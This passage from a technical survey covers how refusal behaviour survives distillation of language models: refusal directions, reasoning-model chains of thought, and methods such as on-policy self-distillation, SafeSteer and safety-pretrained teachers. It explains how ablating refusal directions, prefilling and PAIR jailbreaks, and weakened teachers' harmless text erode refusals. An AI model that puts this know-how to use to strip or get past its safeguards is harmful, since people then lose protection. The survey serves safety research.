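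Redundant features can also serve as backups. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and others, who found refusal features that stay dormant unless an intervention suppresses earlier ones. This would explain why researchers usually ablate a direction at many layers, since later layers might otherwise restore what an earlier ablation removed.

A loss at one layer could fail to transfer a backup refusal mechanism. Suppose a teacher normally refuses because of a signal at layer 12, but can produce the signal at layer 20 if it is missing at layer 12. A student trained to match layer 12 would refuse ordinary harmful requests as often as the teacher. If a jailbreak suppressed the signal at layer 12, the teacher would still refuse, but the student might comply. A loss at layer 20 wouldn't necessarily help if the training prompts were all ordinary, because those prompts don't activate the teacher's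 backup. The training set would have to include prompts that do, such as jailbreaks that the teacher resists.

Haskins and Adams found that distilled students rely on fewer components, which makes it plausible that distillation removes a backup of this kind, but no experiment described here shows that it does. Penalising every layer, as ProCon does, should at least stop later layers from erasing the signal.

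### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can be determined at many more points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four of these models. Three were distilled: the R1 students based on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, and Qwen3-8B. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning and explicit safety training.

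The researchers generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed more than answers from different chains, so the outcome depended partly on the reasoning. For prompts where the chain mattered most, the distilled Llama's outcome often depended on the reasoning's opening sentence. For one request for help with identity theft, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98 out of 1 when the reasoning began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The score was 0 when the reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

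A loss applied at the end of the prompt can't distinguish these two cases. The model computes the prompt's hidden states before it writes the opening sentence, so they are identical in both cases. The student could match the teacher perfectly at that point and still comply, depending on how its reasoning happened to begin.

The same opening sentences had similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, with compliance scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Both students trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the link between phrasing and refusal from it. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test R1 itself. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the chain of thought. That may reflect its training, but the model is also larger than the other three.

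They then extracted refusal directions, either from the end of the prompt or from the whole chain of thought. Ablating these directions increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. The drop is much smaller in ordinary chat models, which was one reason to expect that a distillation loss on the refusal direction would not harm capability. In reasoning models, the direction seems to be more closely tied to useful skills, so holding it fixed might interfere with learning them.

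A developer could extend the loss to the chain of thought by running both models on the teacher's written reasoning. The loss would then at least cover the text that determines whether the model refuses, including the final tokens, where Yin and colleagues saw refusal scores drop sharply. But the deployed student would write its own reasoning, and even if it matched its teacher on the teacher's sentences, it might still begin with a sentence that leads it to comply.

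### Checks for a distilled student

Suppose three students all have refusal directions close to the reference direction and all refuse 90 per cent of familiar harmful requests. The invented refusal rates below, in per cent, show how further tests could tell the students apart.

| Test | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful requests | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The same, with the reference direction ablated | 10 | 85 | 10 |
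| The same, with a random direction ablated | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Unfamiliar harmful requests | 80 | 50 | 85 |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Student A's refusals depend on the copied direction and extend to new requests. Student B has the right geometry but refuses for some other reason, perhaps because it memorised what the training prompts look like. Student C uses the direction too readily.

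The ablation should remove the direction that the loss was meant to preserve. Removing a direction newly extracted from the student, as Chhabra and Khalili did with their pruned models, shows only that the student has some refusal direction. If the teacher and student have different widths, the developer has to choose the student's counterpart of the teacher's direction before training, then ablate that counterpart.

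The reverse test adds the direction while the student processes harmless requests, to see whether its later layers respond by refusing. This test is weaker because Joad and colleagues got refusals with each of 11 different directions. The test needs a comparison with a random direction of the same length, at strengths too low to make the student refuse everything.

Both interventions can also break a model, so an answer should count as a success only if it is coherent. Suppose ablation stops a student from refusing 40 of 50 harmful requests, but 15 of the 40 answers are gibberish. Phrase matching would count all 40, a success rate of 80 per cent, while Wang and colleagues' scoring would count only the 25 coherent answers, or 50 per cent. Ordinary safety tests of heavily compressed students need the same check, because gibberish can be mistaken for compliance.

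Over-refusal tests should include ordinary tasks on sensitive text, such as translation and summarising, as well as harmless questions that contain an alarming word. Maskey and colleagues' results suggest testing each task separately, because an average could hide that a student had become useless for one of them.

The harmful requests used to test the student should differ from those used to extract the refusal direction, train the student and choose the settings. Leaving whole categories out of training is a stricter test than holding back some prompts from each, and requests in other languages, jailbreaks and different prompt formats would be stricter still. For reasoning models, the test should sample several chains of thought per request, since a single refusal may depend on how the chain of thought happened to begin.

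With only 100 requests and one answer to each, a test could easily miss a real difference between two students, because an ASR of 17 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

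## Output-only distillation designed to carry safety

Much of the damage from output-only distillation described so far involved poorly chosen training text. Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student was trained only on harmless instructions, and the students distilled from o1-mini copied long, borderline answers. Better supervision of a student's outputs may therefore matter more than a loss on its internals. Several methods from 2026 rest on this idea, and in most of them the student generates the training text.

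### On-policy distillation

In ordinary, off-policy distillation, the student trains on fixed text, often the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to each prompt, and the teacher reads that answer and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. The usual loss is

L = average over the student's answers of Σ KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

where q_t and p_t are the student's and teacher's distributions at token t, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. This is the reverse KL, though some methods use the forward KL or a mixture.

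Suppose a student opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 40 per cent of the time, while the teacher almost always opens with "I cannot". The teacher's text contains hardly any answers that begin with "Sure", so a student trained on it gets almost no training in recovering from that start. On-policy training uses the student's own answers, so about 40 per cent of them begin with "Sure". The loss then penalises that word and also covers the tokens after it, where the teacher may favour switching to a refusal.

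Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured which tokens this correction affects most. For 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B wrote to harmful prompts, they compared the model's token probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to refuse. The probabilities differed most within the first ten tokens, and the difference decayed after about thirty. It was especially large at openers such as "Sure" and "Here" and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer.

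Cross-entropy on a 300-token refusal gives those ten tokens a thirtieth of the weight. A KL loss is close to zero wherever the teacher and student agree, so it concentrates on the tokens where they differ. Off-policy training on soft targets has the same advantage, but on-policy training also supervises the student after a bad start.

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher can bring an answer back to safety less often as its unsafe opening gets longer. They also found that about 8 per cent of tokens account for 80 per cent of the KL, but 71 per cent of those tokens are unrelated to safety. Their method therefore shortens the student's answers during training and ignores the irrelevant tokens. They report that this halves the computation needed to generate answers and improves safety and reasoning compared with training on every token.

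### Prompting a copy of the student

OPSA, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, so it doesn't need a larger model. The teacher receives an extra instruction before each prompt. For harmful prompts, the instruction is to give only a brief refusal, and for harmless ones, to answer directly. The student doesn't receive these instructions, so it has to learn the behaviour without them.

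The student's safety depends a good deal on the wording of the refusal instruction. The researchers generated 30 instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Three of them scored 11, 71 and 78 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B. In all three models tested, a higher-scoring instruction produced a student that gave fewer harmful answers. Over-refusal also appears to have risen, although the researchers report no corresponding increase. In their appendix, Qwen3-0.6B's refusals on WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, averaged 0.3 per cent with the weakest instruction and about 24 per cent with the two stronger ones.

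The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which also prompts the model to refuse but then fine-tunes it on the resulting answers as fixed text. Each cell below gives the percentages before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. The harmful-answer rate is averaged over three benchmarks, the over-refusal rate over two, and the reasoning score over five tests of maths, science and programming.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning | OPSA's gain in composite score |
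|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 | 0.30 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 | 8.85 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 | 2.32 |

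The composite score is 100 minus the average of the five harmfulness and over-refusal rates, and the last column gives OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe. The gains of 8.85 and 5.49 points therefore combine changes in harmfulness and over-refusal, and are not reductions in ASR. About 5.8 of the 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B come from fewer harmful answers, while about 3.3 of the 5.49 points on Qwen3-0.6B come from refusing fewer harmless prompts.

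OPSA greatly reduced harmful answers compared with the original models, with little loss of reasoning ability except in the smallest model. Over-refusal rose in every model, and Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8 per cent of WildBenign prompts.

The study also fine-tuned each model on safe answers from a 70-billion-parameter R1 model, which is ordinary large-to-small distillation on text. This method had the worst composite score in every case. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the average rate of harmful answers from 27.3 to 34.0 per cent.

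Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe to on-policy training. But OPSA also trains on soft targets, while ThinkSafe trains on text, and only OPSA gives the teacher an instruction for harmless prompts. Training OPSA on the teacher's soft targets over fixed text would separate these effects.

The jailbreak results fit the explanation about early tokens better. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the compliant start of the answer and the model continues it. OPSA had a lower attack success rate than ThinkSafe on this attack in all five models (3.6 against 14.3 per cent in R1-Distill-1.5B). Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models (33.8 against 25.8 per cent in Qwen3-0.6B).

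Researchers disagree about which KL to use. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which gives the teacher copy a written safety policy, uses reverse KL because preventing unsafe behaviour matters more than reproducing every answer the teacher might give. In Fu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-0.6B, however, forward KL gave the fewest harmful answers (11.8 per cent) but the most over-refusal (10.3 per cent). The corresponding rates were 13.6 and 8.5 per cent for reverse KL, and 15.4 and 6.4 per cent for an even mixture, so on this evidence the choice mostly trades harmful answers for over-refusal.

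### SafeSteer

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) built a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a copy of the student at every token. Like Ham and colleagues' Ref-Teacher, it used the refusal direction in the teacher and did not include the student's internals in the loss. The steered copy complied with almost no harmful requests, but it also refused at least 96 per cent of 805 harmless instructions, including a question about cleaning a showerhead.

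A student that copied this teacher completely would be useless, so SafeSteer trains only on harmful prompts and restricts the loss to 50 tokens linked to refusal. To find these tokens, the researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities at the first few positions of the steered model's refusals. They selected the tokens whose probability steering raised most, at the most positions. Using only the first position selected words such as "Sorry", and using the first five or seven also selected words such as "illegal" and "harmful".

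The selection can fail badly. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B generated the text for this step, the list filled with paragraph breaks, and training on it raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1 to 75 per cent.

At each token of the student's answer, the loss is

Σ q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v)), summed over the 50 selected tokens v

This is only part of a KL divergence, and it has a different minimum. If "I" is the only selected token and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, the full reverse KL is smallest when the student also gives it 0.9, but the partial sum is smallest at 0.9/e, or about 0.33. As written, the loss raises the probability of refusal tokens that the student considers very unlikely, but only to a level well below the teacher's. This may help explain why the student doesn't learn the teacher's over-refusal.

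Training used 100 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each. The table gives percentages before and after training. The models chose the most likely token at each step, except in the over-refusal test and one capability test. ASR is an average over seven sets of harmful requests, and capability is an average over five benchmarks.

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 → 0.91 | 2.24 → 3.98 | 71.68 → 71.39 |
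| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 → 1.48 | 1.37 → 2.73 | 68.90 → 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 → 4.06 | 2.11 → 2.24 | 63.61 → 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 → 3.54 | 1.61 → 1.24 | 63.64 → 63.18 |

The Qwen models became clearly safer with almost no downside, although the seven scores for Qwen2.5-7B average 1.60, not the reported 1.48. Llama-3-8B hardly changed. All four models were already quite safe, so the study shows that SafeSteer can strengthen existing refusals but provides little evidence that it can restore lost ones. The over-refusal test used ordinary instructions and phrase matching for the students, so it could have missed refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

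The models also lost more capability when they sampled answers at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.2-3B's capability score fell from 60.08 to 55.63, and its MATH score fell from 35.4 to 23.8. Restricting the loss to part of the vocabulary helped. With greedy decoding, the same model scored 36.8 on MATH after SafeSteer, compared with 29.0 when the loss covered the whole vocabulary.

The researchers argue that steering makes a better teacher than prompting. The Qwen2.5-7B teacher's ASR was 4.46 per cent with their safety prompt and zero with steering. But the prompt was mild, telling the model never to produce harmful content, and Fu and colleagues' results show how much a more strongly worded prompt can help.

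### A teacher trained for safety from the start

OPSA and SafeSteer both draw out refusals that the student could already produce. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested distillation from a separate teacher into students that started as base models. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, was trained on web text that its developers had rewritten for safety, turning the most harmful documents into refusals and educational articles. Its safety survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but it is otherwise a weak model.

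The researchers distilled SafeLM into SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same size and tokenizer as SafeLM, and into Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, which are larger and use a different tokenizer. The loss was 70 per cent on-policy distillation and 30 per cent cross-entropy on chat and safety data, which the comparison models also received. They then fine-tuned each student on GSM8K for one epoch and measured ASR on four sets of harmful requests before and after. Utility is average accuracy on four benchmarks before fine-tuning.

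| Student and training | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, with chat and safety training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, chat and safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |
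| Llama-3.2-3B, chat and safety training only | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, on-policy from SafeLM | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat and safety training only | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.5 |

Before fine-tuning, all the students looked safe. Afterwards, the SmolLM2 student that learned on-policy from SafeLM complied about a third as often as the others. Neither the SafeLM teacher nor on-policy training was enough alone. However, the off-policy version also used forward instead of reverse KL, so the two versions differ in more than the source of the training text.

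This is probably the strongest case for output-only distillation. Durable refusal is one of the main benefits a developer might hope for from copying a mechanism, and here a student gained some of that durability from output probabilities alone. The study doesn't measure the students' refusal directions or heads, so it can't show whether they acquired a mechanism like SafeLM's.

The transfer was incomplete. When harmful examples replaced 10 per cent of the GSM8K data, ASR on another set of harmful questions was 51.0 per cent for the SmolLM2 student distilled on-policy and 57.4 per cent for the one given only chat and safety training. At 20 per cent the two were about equal, while SafeLM's own chat version stayed at 23.2 per cent. The paper uses only one safety-pretrained teacher for refusal and doesn't evaluate over-refusal.

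### Internal weaknesses that pass through harmless text

A teacher's text alone can also carry some effects of its internals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B to several degrees by intervening on the refusal direction. They then trained fresh copies of the same models on the weakened teachers' answers to harmless prompts, and trained control students on the normal teachers' answers to the same prompts.

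The transfer ratio is the student's rise in ASR over the control student, divided by the weakened teacher's rise over the normal teacher. For the weakest Qwen teacher it is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) ≈ 0.61, so the student's ASR rose about three fifths as much as the teacher's.

| Model | Weakened teacher's ASR (%) | Student's ASR (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
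| Llama-2 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen students became steadily less safe. The control students' attack success rates were only 2 and 6 per cent, so fine-tuning on harmless text doesn't explain the decline in safety.

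The finding weakens the argument that a loss on outputs can't affect the internals that produce them. Whatever passed to the student must have been in the teacher's wording, perhaps as a slightly more compliant manner. But the study shows that a weakness can transfer, and a robust refusal mechanism may be harder to pass on through harmless text. The researchers didn't measure the students' internals or weaken a teacher along a random direction, so general disturbance to the teacher might explain part of the effect. They tested 100 harmful prompts, and 19 per cent of the most heavily altered Llama-2 teacher's outputs were degenerate. Teacher and student also started from the same weights, and König and colleagues note that earlier work suggests this kind of transfer may fail between different base models.

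For developers, it means that filtering a teacher's text for harmful content isn't enough to make the text safe to train on.

### Access, cost and tokenizers

Output-only methods require quite different things from the teacher. Distilling from text needs only the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote, although the version that needs the least compute uses just one probability per position. OPSA uses a copy of the student as the teacher, so these probabilities are readily available. SafeSteer's loss uses only outputs, but building its teacher requires access to the model's internals.

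| Approach | Needed from the teacher | If the tokenizers differ | Work during training | Models in the refusal experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on text | Answers | No difficulty | Student reads fixed text | Many pairs, including large to small |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's tokens | Developer must align tokens | Student writes; both models read | Copies, an equal-sized pair, small to large |
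| Matching whole hidden states | Hidden states | Developer must align tokens or compare only shared positions | Both models read text | A model and a pruned copy of itself |
| Matching the refusal direction | One number per prompt and layer | Little difficulty at the end of the prompt | Student reads text; teacher's numbers can come from storage | A model and its earlier self |

Although on-policy distillation relies on outputs, differences between tokenizers can affect its results. SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". The ULD method pairs tokens by position, so after this split every later pair covers different text. With ULD, the Llama-3.2-3B student of Shang and colleagues had an ASR of 23.58 per cent after fine-tuning, worse than without distillation. The results in the earlier table come from GOLD, which first groups tokens that cover the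 same text.

On-policy training takes more compute per prompt because the student generates answers as it trains, but it may need few prompts. SafeSteer used 100 prompts and two H100 GPUs, while OPSA used 40,000 prompts and two to four A100s.

Matching hidden states doesn't necessarily take more time or memory than output-only distillation. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly on student-written answers to maths problems, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Matching hidden states gave 2.7 points more on the AIME 2024 competition problems than the strongest output-only version, ran 1.44 times as fast and cut the extra memory for each update by 54 per cent. It uses less memory because a hidden state has a few thousand entries, whereas an output distribution has one for every token in the vocabulary, or about 151,000 for Qwen3.

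For models of different sizes, Yang and colleagues compare hidden states in a small shared space. The states of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in eight dimensions, and the match got worse as they added more. This method may suit maths better than refusal, because they choose the dimensions along which the teacher's states vary most, and the refusal direction may not be among them. The student's later layers may also be unable to use a matched state, as *OPMD* (2026) points out.

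None of the safety experiments in this section includes a representation-matching baseline. Li and colleagues compared SafeSteer with preference-training and constrained-optimisation methods, Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with fine-tuning on text, and Shang and colleagues compared different teachers and kinds of output supervision. Shang and colleagues also used RMU, which trains on hidden states, but only in a side experiment on removing hazardous knowledge.

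Comparing results across papers doesn't fill the gap. Both SafeReAct and OPSA used SafeChain as a baseline, on what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter R1 model. SafeChain lowered that model's GSM8K score by 25 points in the SafeReAct study but only 2.3 in the OPSA study. Because these drops differ by more than 20 points, SafeReAct's lead over SafeChain can't be compared with OPSA's.

A developer could also combine the two approaches. *PHF* (2026) keeps the on-policy output loss and adds a target for how hidden states change along the same answers. Both models already process the student's text, so a projection loss would need little extra work. It would also help with reasoning models, because it would cover the opening sentences the student writes, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal often depends on these sentences.
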